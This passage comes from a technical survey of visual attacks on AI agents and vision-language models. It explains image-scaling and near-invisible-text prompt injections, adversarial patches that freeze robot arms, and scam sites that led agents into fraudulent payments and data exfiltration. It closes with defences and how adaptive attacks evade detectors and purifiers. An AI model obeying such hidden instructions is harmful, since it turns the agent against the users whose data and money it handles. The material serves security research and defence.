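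The attacker doesn't know the instruction, so the method alternates between two steps. It rewords sample instructions with synonyms until they resist the attack, then adjusts the image to work against the reworded versions. This froze OpenVLA in 95.4% of cases, SpatialVLA in 73.3% and Pi0 in 59.8%. An image computed for a single instruction froze OpenVLA in only 17% of cases and Pi0 in 2.5%. A frozen robot's camera doesn't move, so the perturbation continues to fit the view, and an operator may think the robot is on standby or has finished. But the perturbation was digital, and for the reasons above a change of 4/255 would be unlikely to survive printing.

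It is harder to show that an attacker can choose a robot's movements, because researchers often count any failed task as a successful attack. Taowen Wang and colleagues tried to hold chosen movement values at zero. When they targeted one horizontal axis, the arm moved less along it, which is some evidence of control. But their success rates measure how often tasks failed. Targeting one of the rotations made only 68% of simulated tasks fail, compared with over 99% for each direction of movement, apparently because the arm could often complete the task without that rotation. An attack that controlled the rotation perfectly could therefore still have counted as a failure.

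*Hidden in Plain Sight* has the same problem. Jiahui Han and colleagues report 86% success in simulation for an attacker who sees only the model's actions. But they also list a "success rate" of 23.5% with no patch, the same as OpenVLA's normal failure rate in Taowen Wang and colleagues' tests, so the 86% is almost certainly the share of failed tasks. They report that a printed patch repeatedly triggered the intended behaviour on a real arm, which is the strongest claim so far of an attacker-chosen movement on hardware. Their illustration shows the arm stalling. One fixed action is also much simpler than a new task, which would need a different movement at every step.

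In simulation, Liu and colleagues tested a single patch that disrupts a robot arm's handling of whichever object it lies under. The attacker can choose the object by moving the patch, but does not control what the arm does instead.

Attacks on the vision encoder alone, like the transfer attacks on commercial models, spoil a model's output more often than they produce the output the attacker wants. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) spoiled at least 93% of descriptions on each of four models, but with the same budget they produced the description they wanted in only 2% to 41% of cases.

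These studies describe failures in their own tests, and none reports a physical accident traced to an adversarial perturbation. An attack outside the laboratory could be hard to recognise because the robots also fail often without one. With no patch present, the arm in Xiaofei Wang and colleagues' test failed in 28% of its attempts with the bottle and 42% with the toy. An investigator would need the recorded camera images to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake.

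## Text that the model reads and people cannot see

An attacker can give an agent an instruction by writing it in ordinary words where the model will read it but the user won't notice it. The model doesn't have to misread anything. As the first section noted, this takes no access to the model's parameters, and the same words can work on many models.

### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

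When a system shrinks a large picture before the model receives it, the user still sees the full-size version. An attacker can make the two versions show different things because some scaling methods ignore most of the original pixels.

The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies single pixels and discards the rest. If it shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, it keeps one pixel from each 4 × 4 block, so 1/16 of the pixels decides the whole small picture. Suppose a block is white, with a pixel value of 255, and the attacker turns only the pixel that will be kept black. The average value of the block is then

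$$\tfrac{15}{16}\times 255\approx 239,$$

which looks like a very light grey from a normal distance. In the small picture, the block becomes a single black pixel. By doing this along the strokes of letters, the attacker gives the model black text on white, while the user sees faint grey marks. If the picture shrinks to a tenth of its width and height, the average is about 252 and the marks almost disappear.

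Other methods blend several neighbouring pixels. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out how much of the picture can affect the result. If each side shrinks by a factor of β and the method blends pixels in a window σ pixels wide, the share of pixels that count is at most

$$r\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2}.$$

When a picture's width and height are each reduced fourfold, windows one pixel wide cover 1/16 of the picture, windows two pixels wide cover 1/4, and windows four pixels wide cover all of it. The attacker can't change the window size but can reduce the share covered by supplying a larger picture.

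Xiao, Chen and colleagues introduced the attack in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019). In their main example, people saw a sheep in a picture that an image classifier labelled as a wolf. The attacker has to know the scaling method and the size of the scaled-down picture, but doesn't need to know anything about the classifier. Xiao and colleagues worked out both for four commercial image recognition services, run by Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, using at most 150 test pictures per service. They then hid a sheep in 935 pictures of other things. Three of the services gave "sheep" or "goat" as their top answer for every picture. Microsoft's service tagged more than 60% of the pictures as sheep with a confidence above 0.9.

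Quiring and colleagues asked 36 people what they could see in such pictures. People mostly missed the hidden image when the pictures were made for OpenCV or TensorFlow, two widely used software libraries, and shrank by a factor of more than five. They always spotted it in pictures made for the blending methods of the Pillow library. Pillow blends pixels from a wider window the more it shrinks a picture, so the attacker has to alter so many pixels that the hidden image shows through. Area scaling, which averages every pixel in the block, is also safe. In the example above, it would give the model the same light grey that the user sees.

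The formula also suggests this attack works poorly in ordinary screenshots. With the sizes given earlier for Claude models, a full-screen screenshot shrinks by a factor of only about 1.3. In one of Quiring and colleagues' examples, a hidden cat was visible at that factor, even with the weakest scaling method. The attack is better suited to large files that the attacker supplies directly, such as attachments or uploads.

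### Hidden instructions in deployed products

In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits used the same trick to hide instructions instead of animals. The researchers chose pictures with large dark areas and adjusted the pixels that most affect the shrunken version. In that version, the dark background turned red while the letters stayed black, which made the text readable.

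The main demonstration was on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, connected to Zapier, a service that links applications. A user uploaded a picture that looked harmless. The model read the hidden instruction and used Zapier to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. Gemini CLI offered no preview of the scaled-down picture, and the Zapier connection's default configuration approved every tool call without asking the user. A confirmation step would have given the user a chance to notice the email before it was sent.

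Trail of Bits also got hidden instructions through to Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio (Google's platform for developers) and Genspark, an agent from another company. The researchers first had to identify each product's scaling method, using test images such as checkerboards and concentric circles. Their demonstrations show that the attack was possible on these products in 2025, but they published no success rates. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) repeatedly adjusted the picture in response to replies from one commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report success in 84.5% of cases, compared with an average of 32.1% for pictures prepared without feedback.

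Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, distinguished between reading an instruction and obeying it, which a single success rate can mix up. They used an image generator to blend letter shapes into textured scenes, such as dense foliage or woven fabric. The letters are part of the picture's coarse structure, so the attack doesn't depend on which individual pixels are preserved.

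To test whether models could read the instruction, Zhao and colleagues asked four closed models to describe each picture and any text in it. They counted an attack as successful if the description of a shrunken copy contained the instruction and the description of the full-size picture (512 × 512 pixels) didn't. The success rate was 58.75% when the copy measured 64 × 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 × 128 and 5.60% at 336 × 336. Few agents would shrink a picture to 64 × 64, and Zhao and colleagues treat that size as a stress test. They claim only that the models didn't report the instruction at full size, not that people can't see it.

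Two agents then worked on web pages that contained the pictures. The Gemini 3 Flash agent reported the hidden text in 67.67% of cases but took an action that served the attacker in only 4%. For the GPT-4o agent, the figures were 30.33% and 3.67%. The baseline rates for such actions were 2.33% and 1.67%, so if each rate covers all 300 test cases, the pictures added only five or six per agent. Visible text has been far more effective in other tests, such as *AdInject*, where agents clicked deceptive advertisements. The low rate here therefore probably reflects these instructions and pages more than a general resistance to text in images.

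### Text at 2% opacity

An attacker can also make text so faint that people overlook it, without relying on any change of size. If text with pixel value t lies over a background with value b at an opacity of α, the screen shows

$$v=(1-\alpha)\,b+\alpha\,t.$$

For black text (t = 0) on a white page (b = 255) at 2% opacity, v is about 250. The letters differ from the page by about 5/255 in brightness, less than the 8/255 that many attacks with computed pixels allow. On a mid-grey background (b = 128), the difference is about 2.6/255.

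Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, tested whether models can read text that people cannot see. They studied five open-source agents that run on a PC and operate an Android phone through its debugging interface. A malicious app on the phone drew a transparent layer over the whole screen, with a neutral sentence on it. At 2% opacity, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V each read the sentence in all 20 trials. Qwen3-VL-Plus read it in 19, and AutoGLM-Phone, a small model built for phones, read it in 18. Making the text more visible hardly changed these results because they were already close to perfect.

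The evidence that people can't see the text is weaker. Zhang and colleagues rely on a 1968 study of how well people see striped patterns. They did not test their overlay on viewers. Large letters on a plain, bright page may be easier to notice than small ones over a busy home screen.

The trials also tested only whether agents read the sentence, since it contained no instruction. In one demonstration, the app went further and showed the agent AppAgent a near-transparent notice, styled as a system message, asking it to wait before its next screenshot. The agent waited, which gave the app time to alter the next screenshot file before the PC fetched it, adding an instruction to type a certain text. AppAgent passes typed text through the PC's command line without cleaning it properly, so part of the text ran as a command on the PC. The command was harmless, but a real attacker could have used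 the same route to install software. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often agents obeyed the faint notice, so the demonstration shows only that one agent can obey it.

They found a place on the screen where text is physically hidden, too. Many phones have displays with rounded corners, but a screenshot is a full rectangle and includes the pixels behind the corners. On a Google Pixel 4, the corner has a radius of 132 pixels. At 12 pixels from the top edge, the hidden strip is about

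$$132-\sqrt{132^2-(132-12)^2}\approx 77$$

pixels wide, enough for a few small words. All five agents read a short command placed in a corner. Here the claim of invisibility needs no study of human vision. The agent's software can blank out the corners before the model sees them, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a workaround because the mismatch is in the hardware.

A third method hides text by changing a picture's colour but not its brightness, since people notice small differences in colour less easily than differences in brightness. GPT-4o read text that differed from its surroundings by one level on a colour scale of 0 to 255, and Claude Opus 4.5 needed two levels. AutoGLM-Phone needed 11 to 15 levels to read the text every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could send such a picture through a messaging app and wait for the victim's agent to capture it. They did not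 test this, and many messaging apps compress pictures by discarding fine colour detail first.

Except in that untested variant, the attacker in these experiments needs a malicious app on the victim's phone. For the faint text and the corner text, the app also needs permission to draw over other apps. These are much stronger requirements than posting a picture or buying an advertisement, and an app with such access has other ways to do harm. But permission to draw over other apps doesn't normally let an app press buttons in them or run commands on a PC, so the attack gets the agent to do these things for it.

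### Instructions in repositories and documents

A developer's coding agent may open images from a public repository without the developer looking at them. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) reports a claim by DeepKeep, an AI security company, that it exploited this with an attack called InkJect. In DeepKeep's example, a developer asked a model to add a simple information page to a website. Instructions hidden in an image made the model also add a login system with administrator credentials, which gave the attacker access to the site.

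DeepKeep names GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as vulnerable. It says success varied between the models but gives no rates, and it sells protection against attacks of this type, so the claim needs independent confirmation. The method is plausible given how well models read faint text in Zhang and colleagues' tests. DeepKeep mentions white text on a white background, but in an ordinary image, if both were exactly white, the pixels would be identical and there would be nothing to read, so the text must have been slightly off-white.

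The company also says that tilting or distorting the letters got them past scanners that use text recognition, while the models could still read them. If so, a scanner has to read distorted text at least as well as the model it protects.

A PDF can contain text that software extracts but that doesn't appear on the printed page. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five visible questions, an optional challenge and several hidden additions. Both assistants noticed the hidden text. Two of the hidden requests asked them to reveal which model they were and to attempt a cryptographic signature, and neither assistant did either. But both solved a hidden sixth question, which neither did when given a copy of the quiz without the hidden text.

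Howard ran each test only once, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens. But they suggest why a hidden request might work better if it looks like part of the job. An agent told to process every item on an invoice could treat a hidden extra line as one more item, just as the assistants treated the extra question like the others.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

If hiding text is this easy, an attacker may have little reason to use perturbations. In a 2022 position paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argue that people who attack machine learning systems in practice use simple tactics, and that security teams therefore give low priority to the defences that researchers study. Justin Gilmer and colleagues made a related argument in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They said that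 most work on defences studied an abstract game in which the attacker may only make small changes to a given input, without showing that any real attacker faces that restriction.

Both papers came out before agents that work from screenshots were common, but recent attacks on agents fit the objection well. Infosecurity Magazine reports on two real campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In each, the attackers pushed a fake website up the search results and hid instructions for AI agents, either in text placed off the visible page or in data meant for machines. One site posed as documentation for a Python library and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the authoritative site.

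In its own tests, Zscaler sent an agent to the sites with 26 different models, and four of them made the fraudulent payment. Two others judged the fake DeBank site legitimate, but only when they didn't have the real one to compare it with. The campaigns relied on agents reading the page's code, so an agent that works only from screenshots would not have seen the off-screen text.

Researchers carried out all the attacks with computed pixels described in the earlier sections, and none of those studies documents a criminal using the method against an agent. The phone attacks with faint text may also have been used only in research. Zidong Zhang, the phone study's first author, told The Hacker News that his team had no evidence of anyone using its techniques outside a controlled setting.

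However, a lack of known cases is weaker evidence of rarity for perturbed images than for hidden text. Someone who suspects a web page can find and read the hidden instructions in its code. A perturbed photo contains no instructions to read, and if it only made an agent buy the wrong planter, the owner would probably blame the agent. Investigators are therefore likely to miss some of these attacks, but that is no reason to think they are common.

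The best reply to the objection is that defenders can search for text, so attackers will need another method once hiding it stops working. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, report reliably detecting scaling attacks that replace the whole small picture, even when the attacker knows about the detector. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that reads each picture at full size and in nine smaller versions, and rejects it if text appears consistently only in the smaller ones. On one open model, it lowered the success rate of their attack from 61.4% to 24.3% without rejecting any of 70 clean pictures. But Aichberger and colleagues' wallpaper and Seip and Hein's product photos contain no hidden text for a scanner to find.

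A successful defence against hidden text could make perturbations worthwhile for attackers. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a page, and each success earns the attacker $3, as in the licence scam. If hidden text works on 15% of them, roughly the share of models that paid in Zscaler's test, the attacker makes $450. If agents start to scan for hidden text and the scanners stop nine attacks in ten, that falls to $45. A perturbed picture that works on only 5% of the agents would then earn more, at $150. The scanner and the 5% are hypothetical.

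Cheaper computation would hardly change the $150, because O-Attack already takes only minutes per picture and the attacker runs it only once, however many agents see the picture. Lower costs mattered more when an attack took weeks of a specialist's time, but published code and capable coding assistants may now save much of that time.

The main obstacle is the success rate. The 5% success rate might well fall close to zero for an attacker who wants a payment or a stolen file, because exact commands transfer poorly to closed models. That attacker will probably look for better ways to hide text. Perturbations make more sense for an attacker who only needs the model to misread its input, or whose target runs on an open model.

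## Defences inside the perception module

An operator can try to stop a perturbed image from misleading an agent before the model chooses an action. They can use a vision encoder trained to resist perturbations, clean the image first, combine the model's answers to many altered copies of the image, or check the model's reading against another source. Most of these methods reduce the success of existing attacks, but they often do much worse against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

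### Training the encoder on attacks

In adversarial training, a model learns from perturbed images as well as, or instead of, clean ones. Mądry and colleagues described it as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the correct answer. The inner problem is an attack that uses projected gradient descent to search for the perturbation that does the most damage to the current model. The outer problem is the training step, which changes the parameters to reduce that damage. The search then starts again because the old perturbation may no longer be the worst one. If each search takes ten steps, training needs roughly 11 times as much computation as usual.

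Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues' network for small photographs, which kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks, classified about 87% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with about 95% for the same network with normal training.

Retraining a whole vision-language model on attacks would be expensive, but the image encoder is a small part of it. In the four models that Zini and colleagues attacked, the encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. It holds 0.9% in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that shares its encoder with one of the four. Their attack used only the encoder and still spoiled nearly all descriptions, so a model with an ordinary encoder is exposed however large its language model is. This makes the encoder the obvious part to harden, and since developers reuse encoders, one hardened version could protect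 several models.

TeCoA, a method that Mao and colleagues published in 2023, trains a CLIP encoder so that a perturbed picture still matches the written name of what it shows. This requires labelled pictures, and training on a fixed list of labels can weaken the encoder's grasp of everything else. FARE, which Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024), needs no labels:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\big\lVert \phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

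The original encoder, φ₀, stays fixed while a copy, φ, is trained. The inner attack looks for the perturbation δ that moves φ's encoding as far as possible from φ₀'s encoding of the clean picture, and training then reduces that distance. Han and colleagues' watermarks and Zini and colleagues' perturbations work by moving the encoding in this way. Because δ can also be zero, φ has to keep its encodings of clean pictures close to φ₀'s. An operator can therefore put φ into an existing vision-language model without retraining the language model.

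In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, LLaVA with a FARE encoder still answered many questions correctly under perturbations that left the ordinary version with almost no correct answers. It did somewhat worse than the ordinary version on clean pictures. But the encoders were trained for perturbations of up to 2/255 or 4/255, and many of the attacks on shopping agents and commercial models used 16/255. Under the linear approximation, a perturbation of 16/255 can have four times the effect of one of 4/255.

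Robust encoders may also share weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares otherwise identical question-answering systems built on different encoders, including FARE, TeCoA and the newer SimCLIP. Perturbations computed on an ordinary CLIP encoder transferred poorly to the robust ones. Those computed on one robust encoder transferred better to the others, probably because similar training had left them sensitive to similar changes.

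Current transfer attacks on commercial models mostly use ordinary CLIP models as surrogates, so a company that switched to a robust encoder would probably weaken these attacks for a while. But anyone can download trained robust encoders such as FARE, and attackers could add them to their surrogates.

### Cleaning the image

Cleaning the input requires no retraining, so an operator can also use it in front of a commercial model. The simplest methods assume that perturbations consist of fine detail. JPEG compression splits a picture into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine patterns less precisely. A median filter replaces each pixel value with the middle value of its neighbourhood.

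Another method rounds pixel values to fewer brightness levels. With 16 levels spaced 17 apart, a pixel value of 120 becomes 119. If an attacker raises the value to 127, it still becomes 119, and the change disappears. If the attacker raises it to 128, it becomes 136, so rounding roughly doubles the change. An attacker who knows the levels can choose changes that rounding will enlarge.

Diffusion purification adds random noise to an image, then uses an image generator to remove the noise in small steps until a natural-looking picture remains. The noise has to be strong enough to drown out the perturbation but weak enough for the generator to recover the scene.

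Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested simple cleaning methods against their transfer attack on 50 pictures. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded under their looser threshold of 0.3 similarity to the target description.

| Cleaning method | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% |
| JPEG, three quality settings | 90–94% | 90–96% |
| Resizing to 512 or 768 pixels | 90–92% | 94–96% |
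| Adding random noise | 68% | 68% |
| Median filter | 78% | 64% |
| Averaging neighbouring pixels | 62% | 56% |

Each picture accounts for 2 percentage points, so the differences between the first three rows mean little. The resizing result is also less informative than it looks, because the attack pictures measured 224 × 224 pixels and resizing them to 512 or 768 apparently enlarged them, which discards no detail. Shrinking can have a much larger effect, as it did on Han and colleagues' watermarks.

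The 56% figure probably understates how much averaging helped. Averaging lowered the mean similarity on GPT-5 from 0.55 to 0.30, the threshold for a successful attack, so many of the remaining successes must have been weak. But an agent that needed the true content of the picture would still often have been misled.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports a second set of tests, on six commercial models with 100 pairs of pictures per model. It compares a new attack, IAU-FOA, with two earlier ones under six cleaning methods, including JPEG compression, a median filter, rounding to 16 brightness levels, and DISCO, a trained network that rebuilds the picture.

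| Cleaning method | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| DISCO | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |
| Average of all six | 42.8% | 49.5% | 68.8% |

DISCO removed more than half of M-Attack-v2's successes but less than a third of IAU-FOA's. Cleaning thus helped least against the strongest attack, even though that attack was not designed to get past these cleaning methods.

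Compression does so little against modern transfer attacks because they don't depend on fine detail. Nie and colleagues did not report testing whether cleaning removes O-Attack's perturbations, but when they amplified the perturbations, they found coherent outlines of objects from the target picture. Such outlines should survive compression better than fine noise. Random cropping, another proposed defence, also does little because these attacks already use random crops when computing the perturbation.

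### What cleaning does to small print

The tests on commercial models measured how often attacks succeeded, but not how much the cleaning harmed the model's reading of ordinary pictures. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports both effects for a different attack, which alters an image to change a measure of the model's confidence in its answer. JPEG compression at quality 50 left 38% to 76% of the range over which the attacker could move that measure. It also corrupted 3% to 36% of the model's answers, with a median of 17%. Milder compression, at quality 75, left more of the attacker's range and corrupted nearly as many answers (a median of 16%).

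Documents are especially vulnerable to damage from filtering because a tiny mark can change their meaning. A 3 × 3 pixel median filter, the size used in the IAU-FOA tests, would erase a decimal point that measures 2 × 2 pixels on white paper. The point fills at most four of the nine pixels in any square the filter examines, so the median is always white. An invoice for 12.50 would then read 1250, even without an attack.

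That size is realistic. When an A4 page is shrunk to 924 pixels wide, as in the first section's example, each millimetre of paper gets about 4.4 pixels, so a decimal point 0.4 mm wide is less than two pixels wide. Cleaning a high-resolution scan before shrinking it would do less harm, because the same mark would cover more pixels. But the attacker's pattern could also be coarser.

Diffusion purification could cause a less obvious error by turning an unclear digit into a sharp but wrong one. The generator fills in what looks plausible, and on a blurred invoice a 3 and an 8 may be equally plausible. The purified image would give neither the model nor a human reviewer any sign that the digit had been unclear.

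### Attacks designed for the defence

Cleaning an input can seem to stop an attack when it only keeps the attacker from calculating a useful gradient. Suppose that JPEG compression stores the strength of a pattern in steps of 10. Strengths of 38 and 41 both become 40, so a slight change to the picture leaves the compressed version the same. The gradient through the compression is therefore zero almost everywhere, and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow, even though the model behind the filter may be as easy to mislead as before.

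Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this effect "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and showed how to get around it. The attacker runs the real compression when feeding the picture to the model, but computes the gradient as if the compression had left the picture unchanged. This gradient usually points in a useful direction because a compressed picture looks much like the original. If the defence adds random noise or crops the picture at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as in the printed patches for robots.

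*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

They also listed signs that a low success rate is due to a weak attack rather than a robust model. One is a rate that doesn't rise when the attacker gets a larger budget, as happened in a test by Zini and colleagues. They call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust because their targeted attack succeeded only about 2% of the time, but the rate stayed there when they raised the budget from 0.05 to 0.20 of the brightness range (about 51/255). The attack that only aimed to spoil the description succeeded in 93% to 97% of cases. A well-fitted targeted attack should have done better with so much freedom to change the image, so the result is only weak evidence that Phi-3.5-Vision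 resists targeted attacks.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, even though the designers had already tried to test them adaptively. Many designers had made small adjustments to a standard attack, but the adjusted attack did not target the part of the defence that mattered. An adaptive test depends on the skill and effort of the person doing it, and designers have little reason to keep trying once their own attack fails.

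The attacks on agents already use some of these techniques, but to survive ordinary processing steps rather than defences. WebInject accounts for a monitor's colour conversion, and Gu and colleagues account for resizing and compression. The same techniques can often get an attack past a deliberate cleaning step.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues carried out the broadest recent adaptive test of purifiers. Computing exact gradients through a full diffusion purifier often takes more memory than a graphics card has, so they computed the perturbation through DDIM, a lighter diffusion purifier, and averaged over its randomness. They then tested the result on eight other purifiers, ranging from simple filters and JPEG compression to recent diffusion methods. With a budget of only 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. Keeping the choice of purifier secret, or switching between several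 at random, would therefore offer little protection against this attack.

This result comes from tests on image classifiers, where any wrong label counted as a success. Every purifier fed the same classifier, so the attacker knew everything except which purifier was in use. Forcing a particular output is harder. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report that most attacks of this type almost never succeeded at 4/255 when they had to transfer. Purification may therefore make it harder to force a chosen command, even if it does little to stop an attacker who only wants to cause errors.

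The evidence for vision-language models is more limited. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences that use diffusion models, includes CoDefend, a purification defence for multimodal models. According to the survey, nobody has yet tested CoDefend with an attack that computes gradients through the purifier. The tests of IAU-FOA and of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack applied the cleaning only after the perturbation was finished, so the success rates in those tables are closer to a minimum for a capable attacker than to a reliable estimate.

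### A guarantee from random noise

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size, however it is chosen, can change the output. The best-known method that works for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The defence makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The label can't change as long as the perturbation is shorter than

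$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

The length is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It gives 2.33 for 0.99 and −2.33 for 0.01. With σ = 0.25 and those two probabilities,

$$R=\frac{0.25}{2}\,(2.33+2.33)\approx 0.58.$$

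The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the picture. If 99% of the cloud lies on the correct side of the classifier's boundary, the worst case for the defender is a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the attacker then has to move the centre 2.33 × 0.25, or 0.58, to reach the boundary before the correct label loses its majority.

Now compare this with an ordinary perturbation. If each of the 150,528 inputs of the picture in the first section changes by 8/255, the length of the perturbation is

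$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx 12.2,$$

about 21 times the radius. Spread evenly over the whole picture, the guarantee covers a change of only 0.4 brightness levels per pixel value, which is less than the smallest step that an image file can store. At 8/255, it covers about 344 pixel values, roughly a square of 11 × 11 pixels. It does not even cover turning one pixel value from 0 to 255, because that change has a length of 1.

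More noise wouldn't solve the problem. To reach a radius of 12.2 with the same probabilities, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 5.2, more than five times the full brightness range, and no classifier could recognise the picture. Greater certainty from the classifier would also add little. The defender has to estimate p_A from a sample, and even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the defender could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A was at least 0.99993. That gives a radius of about 0.95 and takes 100,000 runs of the model for a single picture, which is too many for an agent that takes a new screenshot at every step.

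Smoothing may still resist some attacks beyond the radius, but the proof no longer applies there, so the defender needs adaptive tests, as with any other defence. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* makes this point after testing smoothing against an attack that averages over the noise.

### Covering a patch

An adversarial patch can change its pixels by any amount, so a limit on the perturbation's norm describes it poorly. The defender can instead rely on the patch covering only a small part of the image. Masking defences make several copies of the image, each with a different region covered, so that at least one copy hides the whole patch.

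*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defends an image classifier against adversarial patches by masking the picture in two rounds. It first moves a mask across the picture and classifies each masked copy. If every copy gets the same label, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and adds a second mask in every position. If the first mask already hides the patch, the label should stay the same wherever the second mask goes, but if the patch is still visible, the label should change once the second mask covers it. PatchCleanser therefore returns the label that stays the same. The proof that this label is correct holds for pictures that the classifier gets right under every pair of masks.

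PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly and could guarantee the correct label for 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the picture, wherever the attacker put it. Pintore and colleagues' corner patch would fall within that size, as it covers about 1.6% of an A4 page. Aichberger and colleagues' wallpaper patch covers about a seventh of the screen, and a mask large enough to cover it would hide much of what the agent needs to see.

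Masking doesn't suit documents well, even when the patch is small. A classifier can usually recognise a dog with part of it covered, but an invoice may show its total only once. If a mask covers the total, the model can't read it from that copy, so the masked copies disagree even on an invoice nobody has tampered with. Covering a button on a screenshot causes the same problem.

### From labels to generated text

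Smoothing and masking compare labels from a fixed list, but a vision-language model writes free text. Suppose noisy copies of an invoice lead the model to write "1,250", "EUR 1,250" and "the total is 1,250 euros" equally often. All three give the same amount, but smoothing counts them as different labels. Since p_A and p_B are then equal, the certified radius is zero.

The operator can fix this example by extracting the amount and voting on it. Longer answers are harder to protect because each token depends on the ones before it, so a guarantee for the first token does not cover the second. In addition, two outputs that differ by one token may describe the same action or very different ones.

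An agent that has to choose one of 30 numbered buttons is closer to a classifier, and the smoothing proof could apply to the button number. The proof would show only that perturbations within a very small radius couldn't change the choice, which could still be wrong.

### Detecting perturbed images

A detector tries to recognise tampered pictures so that the agent can stop or ask for help. Some detectors look for unusual statistics in the pixels or in the encoder's output. Others run the model on the picture before and after cleaning and raise an alarm if the results differ.

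Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's cleaning tests give a rough idea of what could be caught by comparing a model's descriptions of a picture before and after cleaning. On GPT-5, averaging neighbouring pixels cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 56%. The attack therefore stopped working on at least 38% of the pictures, and a change in the description might have revealed it. More than half of the pictures still led to the attacker's description after averaging, and a comparison could miss many of those. The tests don't show how often averaging would also change the descriptions of pictures that hadn't been attacked.

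An attacker who knows the detector can include it in the calculation. If D is the detector's suspicion score for a picture, the attacker minimises

$$L\big(f(x+\delta,\,q),\,y^{*}\big)+\lambda\,D(x+\delta),$$

where λ sets how much avoiding the detector matters. The search then looks for a picture that misleads the model and also looks normal to the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner got past ten published detectors, in many cases by changing the loss in this way. Aichberger and colleagues still describe reliable detection of perturbed images as an unsolved problem.

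A secret detector might hold up better than a secret purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues liken a detector to an additional ordinary classifier and don't expect detectors to share weaknesses as purifiers do, but they didn't test detectors in their experiments.

Detectors can also raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one picture in 10,000 is perturbed, and a detector catches 90% of perturbed pictures but also flags 1% of clean ones. Among a million pictures, it would catch 90 of the 100 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. An agent that stopped at every alarm would annoy its user, who might soon switch the detector off.

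### Checking one reading against another

A second reading can reveal an error without recognising the perturbation that caused it, if it gives a different answer when the first reading is wrong. For an invoice, the operator can compare the model's total with one from a separate text recognition program and send disagreements to a person.

Comparing the outputs of two readers helps because misreadings transfer poorly from one reader to another. Song and Shmatikov found this with text recognition programs, and Han and colleagues found it with vision-language models. To get past the comparison, the attacker must also make both readers produce the same false total, which is much harder than making each of them fail.

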